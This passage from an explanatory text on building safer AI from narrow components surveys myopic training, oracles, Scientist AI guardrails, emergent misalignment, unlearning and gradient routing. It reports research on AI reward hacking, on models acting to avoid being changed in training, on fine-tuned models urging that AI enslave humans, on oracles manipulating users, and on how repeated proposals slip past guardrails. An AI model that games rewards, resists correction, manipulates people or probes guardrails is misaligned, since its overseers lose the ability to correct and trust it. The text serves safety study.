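If *q* is 1%, the expected harm is at most 100 times what it would be if people chose the action. This limit is useful if people cause the harm once in a billion actions, but not if they cause it once in a hundred. The limit applies to each choice separately, so the risk can add up over a long series of choices.

Drexler's point that strong optimisation for efficiency can suppress subgoals outside a bounded task may seem to contradict Yudkowsky, but the two are concerned with different searches. Yudkowsky wants to limit how hard the finished system searches for ways to affect the world, while Drexler is writing about how hard developers optimise the system itself. The effect depends on the objective including costs, as in:

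score = quality of the result − price × resources used

A component that spends 5% of its computation planning for something outside its task would score lower than an otherwise equal one that does not. Drexler adds that optimising a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task, so the optimising process does not need open-ended aims either.

This pressure works only on resource use that the developers measure, and it may be very weak. A few words of planning add almost nothing to the computation used by a model that generates thousands of words for each task, so training may end before it removes them. If the planning helps the component exploit a flaw in the measure of quality, the gain in measured quality may also outweigh the extra computation.

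### Long-range goals and long-range work

All these methods change what a component's training rewards, but they do not directly determine the goal it acquires. A myopic objective can still produce behaviour that spans many steps. For example, developers train language models to predict one token at a time, and the models write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with MONA might pursue a multi-step reward hack that its training never encouraged, perhaps because of a character it acquired from other training.

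Myopic training can correct a long-range goal only when that goal lowers short-term reward. With a discount factor of 0, a component that chose B for the sake of later gains would lose 0.4 each time, and training would gradually discourage that choice. But a component might never face such a choice in training. One that cared about a company's revenue over the next ten years might process an invoice exactly as one that cared only about getting the invoice right would. Both would receive the same reward, so goal misgeneralisation could still appear later, in a situation where the two goals call for different actions. A component that recognised it was being trained could also choose A during training to avoid being changed, much as the Claude models in the 2024 experiment planned beyond the current episode.

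Some work also seems to need plans that no overseer would approve in advance. In a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Move 37, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty learning the move, because a human overseer could not have predicted its value. Training AlphaGo on outcomes was safe because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the task is running a company, a strange plan that earns a high score might be brilliant or might exploit a fault in the scoring.

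Farquhar and colleagues say MONA can still exceed human performance, partly because people can often judge plans they could not have devised. In January 2025 they nevertheless advised developers not to use it for the systems of the time, because it could reduce performance and developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking in other ways. They expected this advice to change as systems became more capable, particularly if models seemed able to copy themselves. They also saw a case for using MONA earlier where developers could not tolerate even rare hidden failures and did not trust their monitors to catch them.

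## Components that answer questions but do not act

Developers can also leave a component's knowledge broad but limit it to answering questions. A model trained on filtered text can't describe a dangerous experiment that was left out of its training data. A question-answering component, or oracle, might be able to describe the experiment in detail, and even identify the data centre that hosts the oracle, but it has no laboratory, bank account or command line, so it can affect the world only through people who read its answers.

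The idea became prominent in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI need not be an agent. He contrasted agents with tools such as Google Maps, which works out and displays a route, but the driver decides whether to follow it. Bostrom discussed oracles and tools in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He warned that a tool that solves hard problems by powerful search might find a solution its users never intended. The search might also begin to plan like an agent, for example to get more computing power.

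A component that cannot act may still choose its answers for their effects, as XiaoIce's training encouraged it to do. The counterfactual oracle addresses this by scoring only answers that nobody reads. Other designs dispense with answers or change what the system learns to predict.

### Microscope AI

Hubinger's 2020 overview describes STEM AI and also microscope AI, an idea he credits to Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. Developers would train a model to predict some body of data and use transparency tools to check that it does not internally search for ways to achieve an objective. They would then use similar tools to study what the model has learned. People would use this knowledge to make decisions and would never use the model's predictions.

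Suppose a network learns to predict from photographs of the eye which patients will develop a disease. Running the network would help one patient at a time. If researchers could find out which feature of the photographs it relies on, they would learn something about the disease and could then switch the network off.

The choice of training objective is less critical when people study a model instead of acting on its output. A model trained on a slightly wrong objective might contain less useful knowledge, but nobody would be acting on what it produces. The remaining danger is that a model that pursues a goal and can anticipate being studied might represent its knowledge in a way that misleads people. Hubinger's proposal therefore includes a check for internal search, though the check is only as good as the transparency tools.

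The 2021 study of AlphaZero's chess knowledge did something similar on a small scale. The researchers found that they could predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity. But they were mostly looking for concepts that people already had, whereas microscope AI would have to reveal new ones. Some knowledge may also be too complicated for a person to use. Someone who understood exactly how a translation network worked still couldn't translate a million sentences a day.

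### Dangerous plans

Asking oracles for plans raises a different problem. In online discussions in September 2021, Ngo argued that a system trained mainly to predict could understand the world better than people do, yet lack much of what people use to pursue goals, such as motivation and coherence over long periods. In his write-up, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he starts by observing that AI has solved several famous challenges, including chess, with systems much less general than people had expected.

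Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI system has effects in the world, even if its developers describe the task as purely intellectual. He also doubted that the abilities could be separated so neatly. He said it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but could not easily learn to drive blue ones, because the two skills have too much in common. In his view, getting around obstacles in a hard scientific problem likewise has much in common with getting around obstacles in general.

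He allowed some exceptions. He thought it plausible that a superhuman theorem prover need not be an agent, because a simple outer program like AlphaZero's search could direct it. He also said that a system that does science only on observations it had no part in producing might be less dangerous than one that designs experiments. But he could not see how either system could prevent other people from building a dangerous AI, which he considered necessary for humanity's survival. A useful component can meet a much lower standard, and these exceptions cover a lot of valuable work.

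The disagreement is sharper for plans that would have very large effects. According to Shah's (2022) newsletter summary of the debate, Yudkowsky argued that the simplest way to produce such plans is to forecast what might happen, consider obstacles and search for ways around them. If this search has the wrong goal, the plan may be disastrous even if the system that found it never acts.

In a later discussion, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022), Yudkowsky said that having people carry out the plans would not be a significant improvement if the plans were as powerful as he thought necessary. For example, a superintelligent system's plan for building microscopic machines might include megabytes of instructions for tiny manipulators that lay trillions of atoms in place, and no human could check what those instructions would do. If the plans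 were weak enough to be harmless, he thought they would be about as useful as a rock.

Shah was more optimistic. A plan that people carry out can cause a catastrophe only if it is complicated enough that they don't realise what it will lead to. Checking plans therefore raises the level of intelligence at which a system becomes dangerous, and he thought this might give people enough time to do something useful with the system first.

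Ngo proposed a different main goal for the system itself, which is to produce plans with certain properties. These properties, such as deference to a human user, need not be only about outcomes in the world. An oracle that designs transport networks might also score a plan by whether an engineer can follow each step and whether the city could reverse it. Such an oracle could reject a very effective plan because nobody could understand it.

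In Shah's summary, Yudkowsky accepts that such systems are possible but thinks these requirements tend to weaken the reasoning that makes plans effective, and that developers therefore probably won't build these systems first. MONA, which rewards an AI for steps that an overseer approves, provides some evidence for both views. It prevented several kinds of reward hacking, but it would probably also have ruled out AlphaGo's Move 37.

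### Good advice and persuasive advice

An oracle that gives advice might also be rewarded for persuading people to take it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler distinguishes between optimising advice for its results and optimising it for its results if people follow it. Let *p* be the probability that people follow a piece of advice, and *v* its value if they do. If ignored advice is worth nothing, the two objectives are:

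results: *p* × *v*

results if followed: *v*

Suppose plan A is worth 10 if people follow it, but there is only a 50% chance that they will. Plan B is worth 8, with a 90% chance that they will follow it. An oracle optimised for actual results would recommend B, because its expected value is 7.2 and A's is 5. The oracle could also raise its score by making either plan more persuasive, perhaps by hiding its drawbacks. An oracle optimised for how good the results would be if the plan were followed would recommend A, and persuasion would not raise its score.

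Drexler acknowledges that competition could restore the incentive, because companies may favour systems whose advice customers accept. His distinction also does not correct errors in *v*. If the developers left a harmful side effect out of the calculation, a dangerous plan could still score highest.

In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong, who helped design the counterfactual oracle, describes one way a tool could become an agent. Suppose someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they control. The tool is one of those resources, and may be the most capable of them. For almost any goal, the best plan might therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step might not be explicit in the plan. It could happen as part of something more complicated, or the plan could lead people to consult the tool so often and follow its advice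 so closely that it was an agent in practice.

One commenter replied that people can ask for a limited result and tell the system to stop when it is finished. Creating an agent that carried on indefinitely would violate that instruction. Another pointed out that a tool can suggest one plan and stop, but the plan may still be to build an agent. Both points are correct, because the first commenter's instruction limits the plan's result, while the tool in the second example limits only its search for a plan. The planner would also have to consider changes to itself, which a system with no concept of itself could not do deliberately.

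Armstrong's argument requires only a search that covers plans involving the tool and a score that favours them. The tool doesn't need a motive, though his title and some of his wording suggest that it has one. In the comments, he agrees that he can easily construct a toy case that meets these conditions, and that the real question is how far the argument applies to actual systems.

### Scientist AI

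*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would not search for plans. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If someone asked why a crop had failed, the world model might propose drought or disease, and the inference machine would estimate how likely each was. Researchers could use such probabilities to choose their next experiment without training an agent to do science.

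Bengio has since founded LawZero, a non-profit that develops the idea. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a theory of how to train the Predictor, the part of the system that gives probabilities.

An ordinary language model may learn to imitate the goals of the people who wrote its training text, so the Predictor would learn from records of who said what. For example, its data would record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations would appear as facts. The Predictor would then treat a person's plea for survival as an event to explain, like any other.

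A second model, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might account for a record. If someone made a claim, one of these statements must be that the claim is true. The Predictor assigns each statement a probability, and the system can average its answer over several sets of possible explanations. Its target is:

*Q*(*y* | *x*) ≈ *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*)

Here *Q* is the Predictor's answer, *y* is the statement in question, *x* is the context and *D* is the training data. *P*₀ is a prior, which assigns initial probabilities to causal models of the world and favours simpler ones. The right-hand side is therefore what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the data.

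The design depends on the Predictor learning the difference between "X is true" and "people say X", even in subjects where nearly all the data consists of what people say. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn this because a single fact can explain many separate claims. They treat this as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether answers stay the same when researchers paraphrase or translate a question. They do not specify an algorithm for turning ordinary text into suitable records. The Predictor would not start from an existing language model, so developers could not simply convert one they already had.

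### Training without regard to consequences

Bengio and colleagues require "consequence-invariant" training, meaning that nothing in the training process may favour a Predictor because of what its answers cause. The Predictor may learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers, but developers may not reward it for causing particular consequences or choose between versions by how their forecasts turned out after people used them. This rules out the kind of outer selection that made myopic learners fail in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Developers may add later events to the data when they retrain the Predictor, but only as ordinary observations.

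One of their examples is a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step. The Predictor publishes the probability that it will go up, and any forecast between 25% and 75% makes itself true. A Predictor that was steering the number toward 10 would forecast a likely rise below 10 and a likely fall above it. Let *b*(*z*) be the amount by which its forecast of a rise exceeds 50% when the number is *z*. If the Predictor is consequence-invariant, then:

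*b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*)

If it pushes the number up from 5, it must push it down from −5, which is away from 10. The rule therefore excludes a policy of steering toward 10 from every starting point. It still allows steering toward 0, because that treats both directions alike. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on such symmetries, but they do not analyse how many symmetries real situations contain.

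Forecasts that affect their own outcomes also raise the question of which one to publish. The 2025 proposal is to predict what would happen if the AI did not exist or had no effect on the rest of the world, much as a counterfactual oracle does. The 2026 version is to find a forecast that remains correct after people have read it. Sometimes more than one forecast would be correct. A warning that a bank will fail might cause a panic that makes it fail, while a reassuring forecast might prevent the panic. The choice between them affects the world, so Bengio and colleagues leave it to ordinary software outside the Predictor that follows explicit rules, such as preferring the less harmful outcome.

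In principle, this training answers the objection about persuasion because it does not reward the Predictor when people accept its answers. It also fits Yudkowsky's exception for science on observations the system did not help produce, although later rounds of training would include some events that earlier answers had influenced.

### Checking the actions of other components

The Predictor could also serve as a guardrail that blocks risky actions by other components. The 2025 proposal lists several ways to make an agent safer, including specialised knowledge, a smaller range of actions and a short planning horizon. The guardrail would add to these protections where an agent is still needed. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor would estimate the likely consequences before the agent could go ahead.

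The 2026 theory defines the check for the Predictor's own answers. Developers specify a harmful event *H*, and the Predictor estimates its probability if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold *α*:

logit *P*(*H* | release) − logit *P*(*H* | withhold) ≥ *α*

The logit, or log-odds, of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Suppose the threshold *α* is 0.5. If an answer would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, the log-odds increase by about 0.69, so the system withholds it. If an answer would raise the chance from 50% to 60%, the log-odds increase by only about 0.41, so the system releases it, although it adds a hundred times as much risk in absolute terms. Developers who use a fixed threshold would need to consider whether they want this result. The rule also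 assumes that withholding the answer is safe, which may not be true in a medical emergency.

Bengio and colleagues point out that many answers could each pass the check and still add up to an unacceptable risk, so developers must limit the total risk separately.

### The probability of a dangerous Predictor

Training will never match the ideal reasoner exactly, so some error will remain. The main theorem concerns the probability that this error makes the Predictor dangerous, meaning that it adds more than an acceptable amount of risk even with the guardrail. It groups possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the ideal. The result is:

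*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the fraction within a band. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 100, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in ten million.

The theorem follows almost directly from these definitions, so its value depends on whether both factors are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* should be small because training has no signal that favours dangerous Predictors, and that *R* should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to approve harmful messages at 100 critical points for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in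 10^20,000 would make them all.

They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But a neural network's errors are often related. A Predictor that had learned one false rule about emotional dependence might make the same mistake with every user. In an extreme case, a Predictor that gave the same answer to every question would find no added risk in any message and would approve all 10,000. Developers could easily reject such a Predictor, but it shows that one simple fault can produce errors that look coordinated.

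Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly in practice. They suggest training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would show that *R* is not small, but finding none would not prove that *R* is small.

They also leave unsolved part of the problem of hidden knowledge, which is that a network might represent something internally that its answers don't reveal. The Explainer helps because it must state reasons that the Predictor can check, and training penalises reasons that don't support the conclusion. But this doesn't cover knowledge that the network cannot express in words.

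### Plans made outside the Predictor

Scientist AI addresses part of Armstrong's argument, because the Predictor does not look for the best plan. Someone who wants a plan must add a scaffold, which is software that calls the Predictor and other tools. If the scaffold compares thousands of plans by their predicted results, a plan to turn the system into an agent could still rank highest. Yudkowsky's objection also applies, since the scaffold would be searching for ways around obstacles. The 2026 theory does not cover the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. Its guarantees also exclude deliberate misuse and honest mistakes caused by too little data.

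The guardrail could reject dangerous plans only if the developers have described the harm well enough. Bengio and colleagues say that a description of harm that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect description is acceptable because it affects only the guardrail, not the Predictor's training. Keeping the description out of training protects the Predictor from acquiring a bad goal, but a scaffold that searches hard for effective plans will still tend to find harmful ones that the description doesn't cover.

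Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful proposal in a thousand. If an agent submits a thousand different harmful proposals, and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass. Limiting the number of attempts would help, as would investigating an agent after its first rejection. *AI Safety* recommends supplementing the Predictor with other controls that are at least partly independent of it. Controls that were likely to approve the same harmful proposals as the Predictor would add little protection.

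## Making a narrow component from a general model

Filtered training data, STEM AI and the Predictor all require developers to train a new model from scratch, but most developers start from an existing general model. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the best AI systems in any one field are now usually good at every other field too, and that companies usually make a specialised model by training a general one further. This is convenient because one general model can serve many purposes, but it also means that a coding assistant may know a great deal about Roman history and cooking.

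### Narrow skills that need broad training

Convenience may be only part of the explanation, because some narrow skills are very hard to learn from narrow data. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial task about parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. Each input had 64 task bits and four control bits, each assigned to a different set of four task bits. When one control bit was on, the network had to give the parity of the four task bits in that bit's set. When all four were on, it had to give the parity of all 16 task bits in the four sets.

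The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined task. Of these, 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples, typically in fewer than 200 million. The researchers trained another 40 networks on the combined task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples, even though all of their examples were of that task, compared with a fifth in the mixture.

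The simple tasks help because the combined answer can be built from theirs. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the parities of the four sets, then:

parity of all 16 bits = *p*₁ ⊕ *p*₂ ⊕ *p*₃ ⊕ *p*₄

The symbol ⊕ gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. A network that has learned the simple tasks only has to combine four results. Without learning those tasks first, a network has to find the right 16 positions out of 64, and there are about 490 trillion possible sets, compared with only 635,376 sets of four positions. Partial progress doesn't help, because the parity of 15 of the 16 bits gives no information about the answer.

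Michaud and colleagues call this task fairly contrived and don't know how strong the effect is in real work. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text, and that AlphaZero learned chess by training only on chess. But if a job depends on many simpler skills, developers may have to train a broad model and then narrow it.

### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

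The usual way to specialise a model is fine-tuning, which continues its training on examples of one task. This adjusts the model's weights but doesn't deliberately remove anything, so most of what the model learned in earlier training remains. Fine-tuning can also change the model's behaviour far outside the task.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) first reported a case of this. Betley et al. fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

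*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no comment. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The misalignment rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The few questions used were chosen to reveal the problem, so these rates don't indicate how often it would appear in ordinary use.

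For comparison, the researchers trained one kind of model on secure code and another to comply with harmful requests. They trained a third on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user had asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a security class. None of the three showed similar broad misalignment. Since the third model was trained on the same code, the code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the examples seem to imply.

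Other training data can have the same effect. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to continue number sequences, using examples from a model instructed to be evil. They left those instructions out of the training data, but the examples often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Models trained on them gave misaligned answers, most often when the question was formatted like the training examples. The insecure-code models also gave more misaligned answers when they had to reply as Python code. A developer who tests a fine-tuned component only in ordinary conversation could therefore miss a problem that appears in the format the component uses at work. Betley and colleagues also cite others' work in which fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports recommendations produced misalignment rates of up to 40%.

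Stopping training early doesn't seem to be a simple solution. After about 40 training steps, versions of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct trained on insecure code began to differ from those trained on secure code in their tendency to give misaligned answers, while both were still improving at the coding task. The effect also appeared in a base model, which had learned only to predict text and code, so it doesn't depend on the later training that turns such a model into an assistant.

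### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code without changing in any other way. However, *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) found a broad change of persona, or kind of character, to be the easier solution. It also reports that several studies found internal features that correspond to a persona and help cause the misaligned answers. One possible explanation is that a model trained on human text can already represent a malicious character who would write insecure code, so shifting toward that character fits all 6,000 examples. To learn only the narrow behaviour, the model must also learn to keep the change out of everything else, and nothing in the training data requires this. Ngo and colleagues similarly argue that an unrestricted goal can be simpler to represent than a restricted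 one.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong runs that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated questions. This would be expected if a single broad change affected both, although a different training method might still produce a narrow solution.

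Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports misalignment after narrow fine-tuning, but found it very sensitive to minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but most of this apparent recovery came from a difference in response length. After correcting for length, the researchers could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), however, reports that the same insecure-code training reduced alignment in models from all four families tested, including the large Qwen3.5-397B. The effect therefore seems real, but its size and persistence in any particular case are hard to predict. Some researchers also consider training only on narrow data unrealistic, and recommend mixing in harmless examples.

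Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse harmful behaviour that is not directed at a goal, so it is not evidence that the model has a goal about the world. But it shows that fine-tuning a general model to process invoices may also change its behaviour on other tasks.

### Pruning

Pruning removes parts of a trained network. The developer usually trains the network further afterward to repair the damage. This requires the general model and examples of the task that the network should still perform. The pruned network is smaller, but its remaining parts still carry weights from the general model.

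To decide which neurons to remove, Michaud and colleagues measured how much the network's average error, or loss, on the narrow task changed without each one:

score = | loss without the neuron − loss with it |

They then removed the neurons with the lowest scores. If each skill had its own neurons, this would leave a network with only the desired skill.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on networks that had learned two separate families of parity tasks. They pruned each network as far as they could while a little training could still restore the first family's combined task. In many of the pruned networks, a little training could also partly restore the second family's combined task. The two skills shared neurons, so removing the neurons that mattered least to one did not reliably remove the other. The overlap varied greatly with the random starting weights, and in some networks pruning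 did remove the second skill.

Adding a penalty during further training on the desired task worked better. The method, called group lasso, minimises:

loss on the task + *λ* × (sum of the sizes of all neurons' weights)

The size of a neuron's weights is the square root of the sum of their squares, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron that contributes little to the task adds more to the penalty than it takes off the task loss, so training shrinks all its weights toward zero. After 10,000 steps of this training, the researchers could prune more of the network they examined, and they could not restore the second family's combined task at any level of pruning.

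### Distillation compared with pruning

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student usually starts from random weights, so the only thing it receives from the teacher is the outputs. If *p* is the probability the teacher gives to each possible output and *q* is the student's, training reduces:

*D* = Σ *p* ln(*p* / *q*)

If a teacher gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%, and the student gives each 50%, *D* is about 0.37. *D* is zero when their probabilities are identical. A developer who wants a narrow student can collect the teacher's outputs only on the narrow task.

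Michaud and colleagues compared distillation with pruning on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The general network had two layers of 1,200 neurons and recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. The narrow task was to recognise only the even digits, with at least 97% accuracy. Pruned networks reached this target with fewer training examples than distilled networks of similar size or networks trained from scratch. Heavy pruning could also consistently produce networks that met the target with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, which the other methods could not.

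The researchers then turned to language models, with predicting Python code as the narrow task. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and trained it further on Python files. They compared the results with new models trained on the same kind of files, either directly or by distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. Pruned models needed substantially less data than new models of the same size to reach the same performance. Michaud and colleagues call this finding tentative because they did not tune the settings for each model.

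Choosing carefully which parts to prune made little difference in the end. In one comparison, the researchers removed half the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. After further training, the carefully pruned model matched the original's loss of about 1.3, and a model pruned at random reached 1.301. This suggests that Llama has no separate set of neurons for Python, or at least none this method can find.

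These comparisons measured efficiency. They don't show that pruning produces a narrower model, because Michaud and colleagues did not test what else their digit classifiers and language models could still do. Pruning may be efficient partly because the pruned network keeps much of what the general model learned, and unwanted skills could survive for the same reason.

### Unlearning

Unlearning starts from the opposite end. The developer supplies examples of an ability to remove and examples of abilities to keep, then trains the general model to do badly on the first and well on the second. One common method, gradient difference, minimises:

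loss on the abilities to keep − loss on the ability to remove

Another method, maximum entropy, trains the model to give nearly equal probability to every possible output on the unwanted subject. A third, representation misdirection (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity on that subject in a random direction. All three methods keep the network's structure and use most of its old weights as a starting point for the new ones.

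Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether even perfect unlearning of this kind would remove an ability. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English model's outputs on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, so it had kept something useful for Korean that did not show in its outputs.

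The researchers also trained a network with random starting weights to match the English model. This network learned Korean about as slowly as the English model did, although its outputs had matched that model's just as closely. Arithmetic experiments, which aimed to remove multiplication and division, showed the same pattern.

An English-only model isn't normally available, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning to suppress the unwanted ability, then distilled the suppressed model into a network with random weights. The unwanted ability was much harder to retrain in the distilled network, in some cases almost as hard as in a model that had never learned it. Distillation also passed on the flaws of the unlearning. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the suppressed model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for maximum entropy, and the network distilled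 from it was less resistant to relearning.

Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, changes the weights *θ* of the suppressed model to:

(1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*

*N* is random noise, *β* sets its scale, and *α* determines how much of the old network to erase. With *α* at 0.6, each old weight shrinks to 40% of its value before the noise is added. More damage made the removal more robust but took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, but used 60–80% of the computing power and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

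The loss of general ability was clearer in a larger model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B to remove knowledge relevant to weapons. The model became more resistant to relearning, but it scored 4.88% lower on average on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge. Some other methods balanced robustness and general ability similarly in this experiment. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, because they used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data.

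Distillation can also transfer more than the visible task. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-4.1, made misaligned by training on insecure code, generated sequences of numbers. The researchers discarded any sequence containing a number with negative associations, but training another model on the remaining sequences could still make that model misaligned. Lee and colleagues tested whether particular abilities reached the student, but not whether tendencies such as misalignment did. Developers therefore have reason to check the teacher's general behaviour even if they use its outputs only for a narrow task.

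### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Ordinary training doesn't keep skills apart, so they can become entangled and hard to prune separately. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to control which parts of a network learn from each kind of data. Training normally calculates a gradient, which is the change to each weight that would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, depending on the data, so that chosen subjects affect only chosen parts of the network, which developers can later delete.

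Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, and set aside a small part of each layer for biology. Training treated three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Parts of the network in use | Parts that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the removable parts |
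| Labelled as other subjects | All except the removable parts | Only the remaining parts |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The second rule teaches the network to work without the removable parts. After training, the researchers set those parts to zero. At equal performance on other subjects, the resulting model predicted biology text worse than models trained on filtered data. The method needed about 5–6% more computing power to reach a given level of general knowledge.

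This method can also cope with forbidden text that a filter misses. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to confine Spanish to the removable parts of a model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable parts, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once the removable parts had begun to specialise in Spanish, the unlabelled Spanish mostly changed those parts too. Leakage into the rest of the model fell as models got larger, but the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

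*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several removable modules in models with up to 5 billion parameters. One model had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Developers could make a programming component by running the network with only the Lisp module, or a medical one by running the same network with only the virology module. The results were close to those of training a separate model on filtered data for each purpose, but took only one training run.

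The modules slightly reduce general performance. In an experiment with children's stories, the network without a module for a given topic did as well on its core topics as an ordinary model that had completed 94% of its training. For separately filtered models, the figure was 96%. On one removed topic, the modular network scored 61% and the filtered model 65%. High scores on a removed topic are unsurprising, since a model can predict much of an unfamiliar kind of story from what it knows about stories in general.

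Both methods require training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapted the idea to finished models with a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, or experts. Their method, REX, copies the experts that are more active on dangerous text than on ordinary text, and weakens the originals. In further training, dangerous text goes to the copies and changes only them, while ordinary text trains the original experts. The developers then delete the copies. Some dangerous knowledge remains in the original experts and in parts that this training never changes, so they finish with a light application of RMU.

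In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the copied experts lowered accuracy on a test of dangerous biology by 48.4 percentage points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points. Jin and colleagues then gave the model ordinary further training on 250 million tokens. Accuracy on the biology test rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX, and from 44.1% to 78.3% with RMU alone, close to the original model's 83.2%. But in REX, developers reattach the copied experts for this training and delete them again at the end, so the copies can absorb some of what the model relearns. The result is useful to a developer who wants to keep improving a model before release, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when an outsider retrains the released version, which has no such experts.

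### Abilities removed and abilities hidden

The best available test of removal is to retrain a model in the missing ability and compare it with a model that never had it. When Shilov and colleagues did this with their Wikipedia models, a model unlearned with RMU returned to the original level of performance on biology after 50 steps of training. A model trained with selective gradient masking took 350 steps, the same as one trained without biology or related subjects. By this standard, unlearning alone mostly hides an ability, while gradient masking from the start of training removes it about as well as filtering does. In small models, distilling an unlearned model into a fresh network also comes close to removal. There is no comparable evidence that fine-tuning on a narrow task removes other abilities, and pruning reliably removed unwanted skills only when Michaud and colleagues first reorganised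 a toy network with group lasso.

Even removal in this sense has limits. Shilov and colleagues expect that their models can use biological information supplied in a prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could. Roland and colleagues tested relearning with only about half a million tokens, and expect that more data or computing power would restore some of the ability.

The strongest results also concern removing one subject from a model that otherwise remains general. To make a component that can only translate or only write Python, developers would have to keep one ability and remove nearly everything else. The pruning experiments on language models did not check what else remained. Michaud and colleagues think the prospects for making narrow components depend on how general models work. If a model's abilities come from many separate circuits, developers should in principle be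 able to transfer the few that a task needs. If they come mainly from one general problem-solving method, a narrow component as capable as the original may need that method too.

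## Combining narrow components into a capable system

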